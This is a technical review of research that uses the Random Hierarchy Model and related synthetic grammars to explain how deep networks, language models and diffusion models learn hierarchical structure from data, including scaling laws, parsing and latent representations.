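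*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) proposed that deformations are harmless because the informative parts of an image are sparse. If a few lines are enough to draw a dog, slightly changing the distances between those lines still leaves a drawing of a dog. The paper's Sparse Random Hierarchy Model adds s₀ blanks for every informative symbol. Each informative symbol can occupy any of the s₀ + 1 positions in its block, and a blank produces only blanks.

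With s₀ = 1, the string rp from the small grammar could become r··p, where the dots are blanks. If r then produces ·yz· and p produces x··y, the input is

·yz· ···· ···· x··y

Four of its 16 positions are informative. Moving the y one step to the left within its block does not change the class. Such moves are a discrete version of a smooth deformation.

Blanks make the task harder, by an amount that depends on the architecture. Tomasini and Wyart first trained locally connected networks, which resemble convolutional networks but learn separate weights for every place in the input. These needed about (s₀ + 1)ᴸ times as many examples as without blanks, because a weight attached to one place receives an informative symbol in only one out of (s₀ + 1)ᴸ examples. Convolutional networks, which use the same weights everywhere, needed only about (s₀ + 1)² times as many, whatever the number of levels.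 Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why this factor is quadratic.

For a fixed input length, however, blanks can make learning easier, because a sparser input has fewer levels. An input of 64 symbols with s = 2 has six levels without blanks, but only three if s₀ = 1. With m = 8, the sparse version needs about 180 times fewer examples, according to the formula fitted to locally connected networks.

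The main result is that the networks became insensitive to both moved symbols and exchanged synonyms at the training set size at which their test error fell. This held for the simple networks matched to the grammar, fully connected networks, and the standard image architectures VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet.

A hidden symbol can now appear as any of its synonyms, each in several arrangements, and all these versions have the same correlation with the class. A learner that groups strings by this correlation therefore merges the arrangements along with the synonyms. On this account, networks that are insensitive to deformations perform well because discovering the hidden symbols leads to both the insensitivity and the good performance.

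The sparse model thus reproduces a correlation that researchers had already observed in networks trained on photographs. It also predicts that, in these networks, good performance should go together with insensitivity to exchanging small, low-level parts for equivalent ones. Tomasini and Wyart could not test this because there was no established procedure for making such exchanges in photographs. They suggested using diffusion models to do it ("Diffusion models trained on hierarchical data").

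### Sentences whose trees vary

The most serious objection to the RHM as a model of language is that its tree is the same for every input. The first two symbols always share a parent, as do the third and fourth. Phrases in a language vary in length, so the subject has two words in "the dog sleeps" and three in "the old dog sleeps". Anyone learning a language therefore has to learn to parse, which means working out where each phrase ends. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) identifies the regular structure and the lack of ambiguity as the features that make the RHM especially tractable, so results that depend on them might not carry over to language.

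*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes both features. In its version of the model, each symbol has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. If both kinds are equally likely, a grammar with three levels generates sentences of 8 to 27 symbols, typically about 16. For sentences of typical length, the number of possible trees grows exponentially with length. The task is still to predict the root symbol, which is one of v classes.

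When the shape of the tree can vary, short strings of symbols become ambiguous. The symbols abc may come from a single rule that produces three symbols, or ab may come from one parent and c from the next. Similarly, in the English phrase "the complex houses", "complex" can be an adjective describing "houses", or a noun followed by the verb "houses", as in "the complex houses students". The rest of the sentence usually resolves the ambiguity.

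In the artificial grammar, whether a sentence has one possible class or several depends on f, the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that the rules use. A typical sentence whose tree has n replacements has about 2ⁿ alternative trees. Each is consistent with the rules with probability about fⁿ, so roughly (2f)ⁿ of them are valid. If f is below one half, this number shrinks as sentences get longer, and almost every sentence has only one possible class. If f is larger, many sentences have several. This estimate ignores that alternative trees often share parts, but exact calculations for finite vocabularies also show a crossover from clear to ambiguous sentences as f increases.

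The inside algorithm is the best possible method for a learner that knows the rules. It computes the probability of the sentence given each class by extending the upward pass of belief propagation to every stretch of the sentence and every way of dividing that stretch into two or three parts. Parley and colleagues used it to calculate the lowest loss that any network could reach.

### Learning to parse by counting

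Parley and colleagues then built an algorithm that learns the rules from sentences and their classes alone. It first measures the correlation between each pair of neighbouring symbols and the class, averaged over all positions in the sentence. Pairs that come from the same parent correlate much more strongly with the class than pairs that are neighbours by chance. The algorithm keeps the strongly correlated pairs and sorts them into v clusters, one for each hidden symbol.

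The triple abc may be correlated with a class only because ab has its own parent and c happens to follow. For triples, the algorithm therefore first subtracts the correlations of ab and bc, each divided by v, from that of abc. If the remainder points in the same direction as one of the clusters, the algorithm assigns the triple to that cluster's hidden symbol.

Once the algorithm has the lowest level of rules, it marks every stretch of the sentence that some hidden symbol could have produced. Many of these marks are false, because neighbouring symbols often match a rule by chance. Parley and colleagues proved that for a large vocabulary the false marks have a negligible effect on the correlations. The algorithm can therefore treat the marked stretches as symbols and repeat the procedure at each higher level until it reaches the root.

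The number of sentences needed is again the number at which the weakest necessary correlation rises above the noise. If p₂ is the probability of using a two-symbol rule, it is, up to a constant factor,

P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v·m₃·m₂^(L−1).

Apart from the first factor, this is the earlier formula with v classes, m₃ rules at the lowest level and m₂ at every other level. The lowest level contributes m₃ because there are far more three-symbol rules than two-symbol ones, and the learner has to identify all of them. The levels above contribute only m₂ because the clearest signal comes through branches that use two-symbol rules, where there are fewer alternatives. The first factor arises because such branches are not very common, and it equals 8^(L−1) when both kinds of rule are equally likely.

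Parley and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need the same number of sentences, and tested the formula on convolutional networks at three levels of ambiguity:

- With f = 1/v, there is little ambiguity, and the formula predicts that P* grows as v². The learning curves for different vocabularies coincided after the researchers divided P by the prediction. The number of examples also grew with the depth of the grammar as predicted.
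- With f = 1/4 and three levels, there is local ambiguity but the whole sentence usually resolves it. P* should grow as v⁵, so that doubling the vocabulary requires 32 times as many sentences. The curves coincided again.
- With f = 0.6 or 0.8 and two levels, many sentences are ambiguous as a whole. The networks' loss fell to the Bayes-optimal value and stayed there, and the number of sentences needed was consistent with the formula.

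These networks used filters that covered four neighbouring symbols and moved two symbols at a time. The filters were wide enough for either kind of rule, but their design did not specify where phrases begin and end, which changes from sentence to sentence.

A transformer, which has even less of the tree's structure built in, followed the same v² law for grammars with two and three levels. So did a network designed for the task, with separate filters for two-symbol and three-symbol rules applied in the same pattern as the inside algorithm. The constant factors differed greatly. With three levels, the designed network needed far fewer sentences than the transformer, and the convolutional network was in between. An architecture suited to the grammar reduces the number of training sentences needed, but does not change how that number grows with the vocabulary.

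These experiments largely answer the objection that the law depends on a fixed tree. They are less conclusive about how transformers deal with ambiguity, because the transformer was tested only at f = 1/v, where there is little ambiguity. The evidence that networks use the same mechanism as the algorithm is also indirect, since it consists of a match between the numbers of examples they need. No theory yet explains how gradient descent would subtract the misleading pairs or keep track of which stretches are neighbours.

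Every branch of these trees still has exactly L levels. In English, a clause can contain another clause of the same kind, as in "the dog that chased the cat that stole the fish", so some words lie much deeper in the tree than others. Parley and colleagues leave such recursive rules to future work. They also trained their networks with each sentence's root symbol as the label, whereas language models learn from unlabeled text ("Next-token prediction on hierarchical data").

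## Next-token prediction on hierarchical data

Language models learn from unlabelled text by predicting tokens. In the simplest version of this task for the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), the network receives every symbol of a string except the last, which it must predict. The grammar is the same as for classification, with m equally likely rules for each of the v symbols at each level. The root symbol, which serves as the class label in classification, is here another latent variable that the network never receives.

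*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) calculates how many examples a network needs to learn the grammar. A classifier learns very little until the training set approaches a size P*, then learns every level of the grammar at about that size. A network that predicts the last symbol learns in stages, starting with the symbols closest to the target in the tree.

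### Correlations that fade with distance

Extending the earlier two-bit example to a taller tree shows why. With 90% copying accuracy at every step, two leaves with the same parent are two copying steps apart and agree 82% of the time. Leaves that share only a grandparent are four steps apart and agree 70% of the time, and leaves that share only a great-grandparent agree 63% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the excess over chance shrinks by about a third with each level. The random error in a measured frequency falls as 1/√P, so each level takes about 2.4 times as many examples to detect as the one before.

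In the RHM, each extra level divides the correlation by m. Let ℓ be the height of the lowest common ancestor of the last symbol and some other symbol, and f = m/v^(s−1) the fraction of all possible strings of s symbols that the rules use. The typical correlation between the two symbols is √((1−f)/(v³m^(2ℓ−1))), and the sampling noise is 1/√(v²P). They are equal at

P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1)/(1−f).

This is the number of choices that determine the two symbols, multiplied by 1/(1−f). There are v choices for the common ancestor, m for its rule, and m² for each level below, because each of the two branches needs a rule. If f = 1, every string is possible and equally likely, so the context contains no information about the last symbol.

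Cagnetta and Wyart also estimated how many values of the last symbol remain possible once the network can use the context up to level ℓ. For s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, the formulas give these values:

| Height ℓ of the common ancestor | Usable context symbols | Examples needed | Possible last symbols, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

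At the first threshold, the network learns which symbols can come last, given the symbol just before. At the second, it can detect how the neighbouring pair correlates with the last symbol. As in classification, it can then group synonyms and replace each pair with its hidden parent. It needs no further data to learn the hidden symbols higher up in the same part of the tree.

Learning from correlations takes far fewer examples than memorisation. This grammar has about 67 million strings of 8 symbols and 10¹⁵ strings of 16, and a model that counted whole strings would have to see most of them. A network that learns from correlations needs 1.4 million examples to use a context of 8 symbols and about 90 million to use one of 16.

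The thresholds also produce a scaling law. Each stage takes m² times as many examples as the one before and reduces the remaining avoidable uncertainty by a factor of about 1/f. In a deep grammar, the steps therefore follow a power law with exponent log(1/f)/(2 log m), which is 1/3 in this example. So a gradual decline over many orders of magnitude can consist of separate, fairly sudden drops.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar with L = 3, and the loss fell in steps near the predicted thresholds. Networks given a shorter context followed the same curve until they had used the whole context, then stopped improving. They also tested how a convolutional network trained on a four-level grammar responded when they changed either a hidden symbol or only the rule that expanded it. Near each threshold, the deeper layers became insensitive to the choice of rule but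 still responded to the symbol, so they had come to represent the hidden symbol itself.

### A small test on real text

Natural sentences do not share a fixed tree, so their correlations fade gradually instead of in steps. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the amount of data still limits how much context a network can use. They tested this on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, with single characters as tokens.

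In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between two characters falls roughly as t^(−1.4), where t is the distance between them. Since the noise falls as P^(−1/2) with the number of training examples P, correlations at distance t become detectable when P reaches about t^2.8. Doubling the usable context therefore takes about seven times as many examples. For Wikipedia, the exponent is about 3.1, so doubling the context takes between eight and nine times as many.

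They then trained small transformers on windows of different lengths. Each learning curve flattened at a training set size that grew with the window, and the curves coincided after rescaling with the power measured from the correlations. This is good evidence for the conjecture, because the correlations come from the text alone. It is weaker evidence that the networks reconstructed a hierarchy, since any text whose correlations decay in this way could produce the same flattening. They also measured the slope of the learning curves, about 0.095 for Wikipedia, from the trained networks, whereas "Predicting the scaling exponents of language models" later predicted it.

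### When the window itself is too short

Even with unlimited training data, a model can lack context because its window is too short. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, studied this problem in trees of noisily copied bits like the one above. In the true language, the root bit biases the whole sequence towards +1 or −1, so the sum of all tokens varies widely. A model with a short window gradually loses information about the root as it generates a sequence. Its sequences therefore resemble many loosely connected pieces, and the sum of their tokens varies too little and follows a bell curve. Transformers trained on sequences of 6,561 tokens closely matched these predictions across a wide range of window sizes.

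The errors are more serious when the language has strict rules. In a second version, each node has one of three colours, which must differ from its parent's. Models with short windows almost always generated sequences that no valid tree could produce, although each short stretch looked correct.

Gaitonde and colleagues proved that a model's context window must grow in proportion to the sequence length n to reproduce such languages. A model that can write notes to itself needs only about log n bits of working memory, enough to track its place in the tree. Transformers that generated such notes as extra tokens matched the true language with far shorter windows. These experiments used only synthetic languages, for which the researchers know exactly what the notes should contain.

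### Convolutional networks beat the prediction

The correlation argument applies equally to all architectures, but Cagnetta and Wyart had already noticed differences between architectures that it could not explain. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks on four-level grammars. The transformers followed the predicted thresholds, but the convolutional networks learned from much less data.

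The argument fails because it treats each position in the string as a separate problem. It assumes the learner must measure how strings far from the last symbol correlate with that symbol in order to group them as synonyms, which takes a great many examples. But the rules are the same at every position, so once a learner has grouped the synonyms nearest to the last symbol, where the correlation is strongest, it could apply the same groups to the whole string.

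A convolutional network does this automatically because it uses the same weights at every position. After about v·m³ examples, it can replace all the input strings with their hidden parents. It can then correlate the last symbol with strings of these parents, which are one level closer to it in the tree. Going up a level still lengthens the path on the side of the last symbol, but no longer on the side of the context, so each stage takes only m times as many examples instead of m². From the second level on, the thresholds become

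v·m^(ℓ+1)/(1−f).

In the grammar with v = 32 and m = 8, the third stage then takes about 175,000 examples instead of 1.4 million, a fourth takes 1.4 million instead of 90 million, and the scaling exponent doubles. In the main comparison, with v = 16 and m = 4, the predicted exponents were 1/2 for transformers and 1 for convolutional networks, and both kinds of network matched these predictions.

Two control experiments support this explanation. The convolutional networks were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and the transformers with Adam, so Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a transformer with plain gradient descent. It learned more slowly, but its loss fell with the same exponent. They then trained locally connected networks, which are convolutional networks without shared weights. These matched the convolutional networks for the first two steps, where sharing weights should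 make no difference. Afterwards they fell behind, and their loss curve had the same shape as the transformer's. The convolutional networks' advantage therefore comes from shared weights, not local connections.

The convolutional networks' filters exactly matched the blocks of this grammar's fixed tree, so the result does not imply that such networks are better suited to language. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention may have the advantage when the tree varies or when rules depend on context. The comparison does show that two architectures trained on identical data can have different scaling exponents, so the statistics of the data alone do not determine the exponent.

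### Common and rare rules

All rules in the standard RHM are equally likely, but words in a text follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made the rule probabilities on one level follow a power law too. The rule of rank k has probability p_k proportional to k^(−(1+a)), so lowering a puts more weight on rare rules. The effect of this change depends on the task.

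In classification with unequal rules at the lowest level, a string produced by a rare rule appears in few examples, and recognising it takes about v·m^(L−1)/p_k of them. With P examples, the network therefore knows the rules up to a rank K that grows as P^(1/(1+a)). The rules it does not know have a total probability proportional to K^(−a). The error then falls as

(P/(v·m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1 the exponent is 1/2. The hierarchy determines only how many examples the network needs before the power law begins.

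Convolutional networks trained on two-level grammars followed the predicted curves for several values of a. When Cagnetta and colleagues fixed a at 1 and varied m, dividing P by v·m^(L−1) made the curves coincide. Putting the rules with unequal frequencies on the upper level gave a similar curve. Unequal rule frequencies can thus explain why classifiers improve gradually on natural data.

Marcus Hutter had earlier derived the same exponent for a learner that memorises examples, each with a single feature, and fails on any feature it has not seen. In the grammar, memorising whole inputs would be useless because each input is extremely rare. The networks instead memorise individual rules and can classify new combinations of rules they know.

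For next-token prediction, the rule frequencies affect the details of the learning curve and the lowest possible loss, but not the exponent over many stages. The first stage resembles Hutter's model, since the network has to learn individually which symbols can complete the last string, and its loss approaches the first plateau as P^(−a/(1+a)). At every later stage, rare rules again take longer to learn than common ones, but this delay is the same at each stage, and successive stages remain a factor of m² apart. The hierarchy therefore sets the exponent over many stages.

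Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with four-layer transformers on a grammar with v = 32 and m = 8. They varied the probabilities of the lowest-level rules, from all rules being equally likely to each symbol always using the same rule. This changed the lowest possible loss, but every curve approached it with an exponent of about 1/3. They take this as a reason to look for the origin of language models' scaling laws in the hierarchy of language rather than in word frequencies. They made the probabilities unequal on only one level at a time, and they expect the conclusion to hold when all levels are unequal but did not test it.

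### Predicting latent variables instead of tokens

Leading language models train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens, over a hundred thousand times more than a child encounters before reaching adult competence. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) investigated whether the training target partly explains this gap in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*. Some methods, such as data2vec and JEPA, train a network to predict its own internal representation of a hidden part of the input rather than the raw tokens.

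Learning hidden symbols by predicting tokens takes more examples at higher levels of the tree. The target is always a token at the bottom, even after the network has reconstructed the hidden symbols up to some level. Each further level adds one more random choice of rule between that token and the symbols the network must group, which multiplies the number of examples needed by m. Recovering every level below the root takes about v·m^(L+1) examples.

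If the target is a hidden symbol on the same level as the strings to be grouped, only three choices of rule separate the target from the strings at any level. Each level then takes about v·m³ examples, and the network can use the same examples for every level, so the total does not depend on depth, apart from a logarithmic factor. For v = 16, m = 8 and L = 4, this is about 8,000 examples instead of 520,000, ignoring constant factors.

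Korchinski and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm. Like the counting procedure for classification, it groups synonyms level by level, but it identifies them by how often each symbol appears at a fixed place in a neighbouring string rather than by the class. They proved that v·m³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to recover every level below the root. The proof assumes that all valid strings are about equally common, that different hidden symbols have clearly different neighbours, and that the clustering method tolerates small errors. No method can recover the root symbols from unlabelled data, because the strings contain no information about which top-level rules belong together.

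They ran three tests, all on synthetic grammars. Since the theory predicts that the number of examples grows as m³, they fitted the power of m:

| Method | Levels in the grammar | Fitted power of m |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering algorithm | 5 | 3.1 ± 0.3 |
| Stack of small networks, each predicting its own latent variables | 4 | 2.9 (+0.4/−0.3) |
| data2vec | 4 | 2.8 (+0.3/−0.4) |

The number of examples the stacked networks needed did not change as the grammar's depth increased from three to seven levels. Transformers the same size as the data2vec network, trained to fill in masked tokens, followed the much steeper m⁵ law for tokens.

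The data2vec result is the most surprising, because nothing in the method refers to a hierarchy. One copy of the network, the student, receives a string with 15% of its symbols masked. At each masked position, it is trained to predict the activations of a second copy, the teacher, which receives the full string. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. At first the teacher's activations mainly reflect the input symbols, so the student learns to group the lowest-level synonyms. As the teacher's weights catch up, its activations also reflect the hidden symbols that the student has found. The student then learns to predict these, and the process moves up the tree one level at a time. In support of this account, the representations of synonyms at all three hidden levels below the root became similar at training set sizes proportional to v·m³.

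The m⁵ result for masked tokens differs from the 2025 comparison, where the corresponding threshold for transformers in a four-level grammar grows as m⁷, probably because the tasks differ. In the 2025 experiments, the last symbol was always the target, so a transformer could learn about distant strings only through weak correlations. With random masking, every string is sometimes next to a target, which probably lets a transformer group synonyms everywhere at an early stage, even without shared weights.

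These results make it plausible that latent prediction would reduce how much data language models need, but they do not show that it would. The theory assumes that the tree is fixed and that each string has only one possible parent. Korchinski and colleagues propose training data2vec and a next-token model with the same architecture on increasing amounts of natural data. The theory predicts that data2vec should have a large advantage when data are scarce, and that this advantage should disappear when data are plentiful.

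### Slow correlations inside language models

Researchers have also used the RHM to interpret measurements of trained language models. At each position in a text, each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers, its activations. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar these activations are at positions a given distance apart. In both synthetic and real data, the similarity decreases more slowly with distance in deeper layers. They propose that deeper layers represent more abstract latent variables, which stay the same over longer stretches of text.

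They checked this directly in the grammar by training a five-layer transformer on strings of 32 symbols and measuring how strongly its activations represented each of the 63 nodes of the tree. The first layer represented the parent of each pair of symbols once the pair was complete, and the second represented the grandparent of each group of four once the group was complete. The third and fourth layers matched the levels of the tree less exactly. In the fourth layer, the correlation dropped at distances of 2, 4 and 8, where the stretches governed by the relevant hidden symbols end. The persistence of these symbols accounted for 55–95% of the measured correlation. During training, the correlation at longer distances appeared in stages, as the network learned the corresponding levels.

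The latent variables of real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used features from sparse autoencoders in their place for five pretrained models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that split a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured each feature's persistence, the number of consecutive tokens for which it stayed active. Both persistence and the total correlation tended to rise with depth, although persistence levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Shuffling the token positions removed most of the rise in persistence, so the rise does not simply reflect how often features are active.

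They also subtracted individual features from the activations. Removing one highly persistent feature lowered the correlation by 3–13%, depending on the model and text, while removing an active but short-lived feature changed it by less than 1%. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, because a feature that is active at both positions adds to their similarity, but the size of the reduction from a single feature is more informative. The measurements on real models thus link slow correlations to persistent features, but only the grammar experiments establish that such features correspond to levels of a hidden tree.

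### Why translations have similar representations

A sentence and its translation have similar representations in the middle layers of multilingual language models, but less similar ones near the input and output. Under the more general platonic representation hypothesis, suggested by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, models trained on very different data converge on a shared representation of reality. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains the similarity between translations with a multilingual RHM. Its two languages share the symbols and rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different ones at the lower levels. To produce a sentence and its translation, the RHM generates the upper part of the tree once and completes it separately in each language.

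The best next-token predictor for this data is belief propagation, which runs up from the observed tokens to the shared hidden symbols and then down to the next token. If a network's layers carry out these steps in order, the middle layers contain the most shared information. They also retain lower-level information that the network needs for its prediction, so the representations never become identical.

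Eight-layer transformers trained on the synthetic languages had this pattern. Doshi and colleagues measured similarity by checking whether sentences close together in one language have translations close together in the other. Similarity increased with the number of levels the languages shared and with the amount of training data. It also appeared between two networks each trained on only one of the languages. The theoretical calculation reproduced these trends, though Doshi and colleagues chose one of its parameters, how quickly used information fades from later layers, to match the trained transformers.

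Two languages can have similar geometry but represent the same hidden symbol in different directions. To test whether the directions matched, Doshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a shared symbol from the representations of one language, then applied it to the other. It worked only if the network's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Halving the share of mixed sentences doubled the training data required, and without any mixed sentences the classifier did not transfer well, however much data the network had. They showed this only for the synthetic languages, although earlier studies had found that mixed-language text improves alignment in real models.

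The theory also led to a new prediction about real models. Much of a layer's content, including details specific to one language, comes from the previous layer. Subtracting everything that a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should therefore leave mostly new, more abstract information, which translations should share more. Doshi and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences from the European Parliament with their Polish and Romanian translations. In most layers, the remainder was more similar across languages than the original activations. This is a stronger test than the known peak in the middle layers, which the model had been built to explain. However, the result is not specific evidence for a tree-structured grammar, since any network that computes shared meaning step by step while carrying language-specific details along could produce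 it.

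## Diffusion models trained on hierarchical data

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise a little at a time, using a network's estimate of the clean example at every step. The network learns to make this estimate by training on noisy examples. For images, noise is added over T steps, each making a small random change to every pixel, until nothing of the image remains. For text, adding noise usually means masking tokens, with a fraction t/T of them masked at step t.

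For the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), belief propagation can compute the best possible estimate of the clean data exactly, using the noisy symbols to set the starting probabilities at the leaves of the tree. Researchers can therefore calculate how an ideal diffusion model would behave without training one. For natural data, the best possible estimate is unknown.

### Losing the class but keeping the parts

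*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) uses this approach to analyse forward-backward experiments, in which researchers add noise to an example up to time t, let the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. The result is nearly identical to the original when t is small and unrelated to it when t reaches its maximum, T.

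For the theory, they used a simplified form of noise. At each leaf, the correct symbol has probability p, and the other symbols share the rest equally. The correct string of s leaves then has probability pˢ, and all the wrong strings together have probability 1 − pˢ. The grammar's rules use only a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of all possible strings, so the denoiser can rule out most of the wrong ones. For a large vocabulary, the correct parent symbol has an average probability of about

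p′ = pˢ/(pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)).

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the probability at each higher level, up to the class. If p is close to 1, an error probability of 1 − p at one level becomes about sf(1 − p) at the next, because the parent depends on s symbols that could each be wrong, and the rules leave a fraction f of errors undetected. If sf is greater than 1, even slight noise grows on the way up, and in a deep tree it hides the class completely.

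If sf is less than 1, the outcome depends on the noise level. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, sf is 0.5, and the full formula, which corrects for the finite vocabulary, gives a threshold of p ≈ 0.29. If the correct symbol has a probability of 40% at the leaves, the correct class ten levels up has a probability of 99%, but if the symbol has only 20%, the class has 3%, the chance level for 32 classes. In a deep tree, the class is therefore lost suddenly as the noise increases. Exact belief propagation on ten-level grammars closely matched this calculation.

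The leaves have no such threshold. Each leaf's noisy value gives some information about it regardless of the higher levels, so the chance of recovering it declines smoothly as noise increases. Once the noise exceeds the threshold, the denoiser generates a sample from a new, random class, but that sample can still contain pieces of the original.

### The test on photographs

Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs, using a diffusion model that received no class labels. In one case a dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and in another a car turned into a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

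The hidden variables of a photograph are unknown, so the researchers used the layers of ConvNeXt, a trained image classifier, in their place. Its early layers respond to small local features and its late layers to whole objects. For 10,000 photographs, they measured how similar each layer's activations were before and after the experiment. Similarity dropped sharply at about t = T/2 in the output layer but declined smoothly in the first layers. Beyond the drop, similarity was highest in the first layers, reversing the earlier order. Three other classifiers showed the same pattern, as did a network trained on RHM strings when belief propagation did the denoising.

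Diffusion on data from a simple magnet also commits to a class at a definite time ("Samples from Ising models and spin glasses"), so the sudden loss of the class is not in itself evidence of a hierarchy. The reversed order is more specific to hierarchical data. When Sclocchi and colleagues tried a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, every layer of the classifier changed along with the class, and the curves did not cross. The ImageNet result still matches the theory only qualitatively, because the theory predicts that the curves cross but not that they cross at T/2. Predicting the time would require values of s and f for photographs, which nobody has measured.

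*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* treats the survival of low-level features as complementary to a 2020 report by Jonathan Ho and colleagues that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, although the two seem to contradict each other. In terms of pixels, broad areas of light and dark outlast fine texture. But a low-level feature in the hierarchical sense can be a small part of an object, such as an eye or a nose, rather than a fine spatial detail.

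### Changes that come in blocks

When a hidden symbol changes, many of the tokens below it change too. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* derives a measurable prediction from this. Researchers run the forward-backward experiment many times from the same starting string, record which tokens change, and calculate how strongly the changes at different positions are correlated. The susceptibility is the sum of all these correlations divided by the sum of each token's correlation with itself, and is roughly the number of tokens that change together.

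At low noise, only hidden symbols near the bottom of the tree change, so the blocks are short. Near the class transition, even the highest symbols change in some runs but not in others, and long stretches of the string change or stay the same with them. At still higher noise, the high-level symbols change in almost every run, so they add little to the correlations, which depend on differences between runs. The typical block length therefore peaks at the transition.

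In an infinitely deep tree, the length diverges as |ε − ε*|^(−ν), where ε is the noise level and ε* is its value at the transition. The exponent ν is ln s / ln F′, where F′ is the factor by which a small deviation from the threshold probability grows at each level. For the grammar with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the paper gives ν ≈ 1.78, so halving the distance to the transition makes the blocks about 3.4 times as long. Simulations on strings of 512 tokens agreed with the theory. When the noise was masking, the peak came with about 30% of tokens masked.

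The researchers then looked for the same peak in natural data. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles, masked some of the tokens, and refilled them with a diffusion language model. One passage described a besieged American position in the Korean War. With 10% of its tokens masked, most of the text stayed the same. With 50% masked, it still described the siege but with different incidents, and with 90% masked it became an account of an archaeological site. On average, the distance over which changes were correlated grew to seven or eight tokens at about 60% masking and then shrank. For ImageNet photographs divided into 49 patches, the susceptibility peaked at 0.6 to 0.7T, where the class also changed.

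Correlated data do not always produce such a peak. In a control experiment with a random Gaussian field whose correlations fall off as a power of distance, the length over which changes were correlated kept growing until t = T. This rules out one simple alternative to a hierarchy, but a mixture of a few classes without finer structure would probably also produce a peak in susceptibility, because everything that depends on the class would change together.

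The theory also does not predict where the peak should lie in real data, and the peak appeared at a masking fraction twice as high in text as in the grammar. The paper's conclusion that the peak establishes a phase transition in language is too strong, since a gradual change could also produce correlations over seven or eight tokens.

### Learning the rules from the bottom up

These calculations assume a perfect denoiser. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) investigated how many examples a network needs to learn the grammar. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that condenses its input in stages and then expands it again, on different numbers of RHM strings. They then generated 1,024 strings from each model and checked which rules the strings followed.

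The models learned the lowest-level rules first. Those trained on an intermediate number of examples generated strings in which every short stretch was valid but the stretches did not fit together.

The explanation is much the same as for next-token prediction. The network has to memorise the valid lowest-level strings, which takes about vm examples. It then groups synonyms, level by level, by their correlations with the token it has to restore. From the second level on, learning the rules at level ℓ takes about

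v·m^(ℓ+1)

examples, which is the same rate of growth as for convolutional networks that predict the last symbol of a string.

Favero and colleagues found that, in two-level grammars, the number of training examples needed for half the generated strings to follow the top-level rules grew as m³, as predicted. The number needed by an algorithm that clusters strings by their correlations with a token also grew as m³. As the training set grew, the network's internal representations became insensitive to exchanges of synonyms at progressively higher levels.

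The researchers found that models trained on natural data learn in a similar order. They trained a 165-million-parameter diffusion language model on web pages. Until it had processed about 70 million tokens, the tokens it generated had no measurable correlations. After that, the correlations extended over longer and longer distances. After a billion tokens, the model often put words together plausibly but did not form coherent sentences. After ten billion, its sentences were more coherent, but one sample changed topic from a walk at the beginning of winter to a match against Juventus.

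During training on ImageNet, an image model first produced textures, then vague coloured regions, then parts of objects and finally whole scenes. To measure this, Favero and colleagues passed generated and real pictures through a trained classifier and compared the statistics of its activations. The statistics matched first in the early layers and later in the deeper ones.

This agreement is also qualitative, because natural data have no known value of m and the researchers did not predict how fast the coherent stretches should grow. As in the earlier tests on Shakespeare and Wikipedia, correlations that weaken with distance could produce the same result even if the data had no tree structure.

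### Bias before memorisation

Researchers commonly stop training a diffusion model when its test loss, the error on examples outside the training set, is lowest, to keep it from memorising its training set. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) show in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the model's outputs can already be getting closer to its training examples by then. They call this biased generalisation.

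Researchers trained diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale photographs of faces, then used pairs of models to generate pictures from the same noise. If both models have learned only what faces have in common, they should produce the same face. Early in training, the two models' pictures became more alike. They then began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum, and some developed features of the nearest faces in their own model's training set. A standard test for copying did not detect this change. The test counts a picture as a copy if it is more than three times closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest, and fewer than one picture in a thousand met this criterion.

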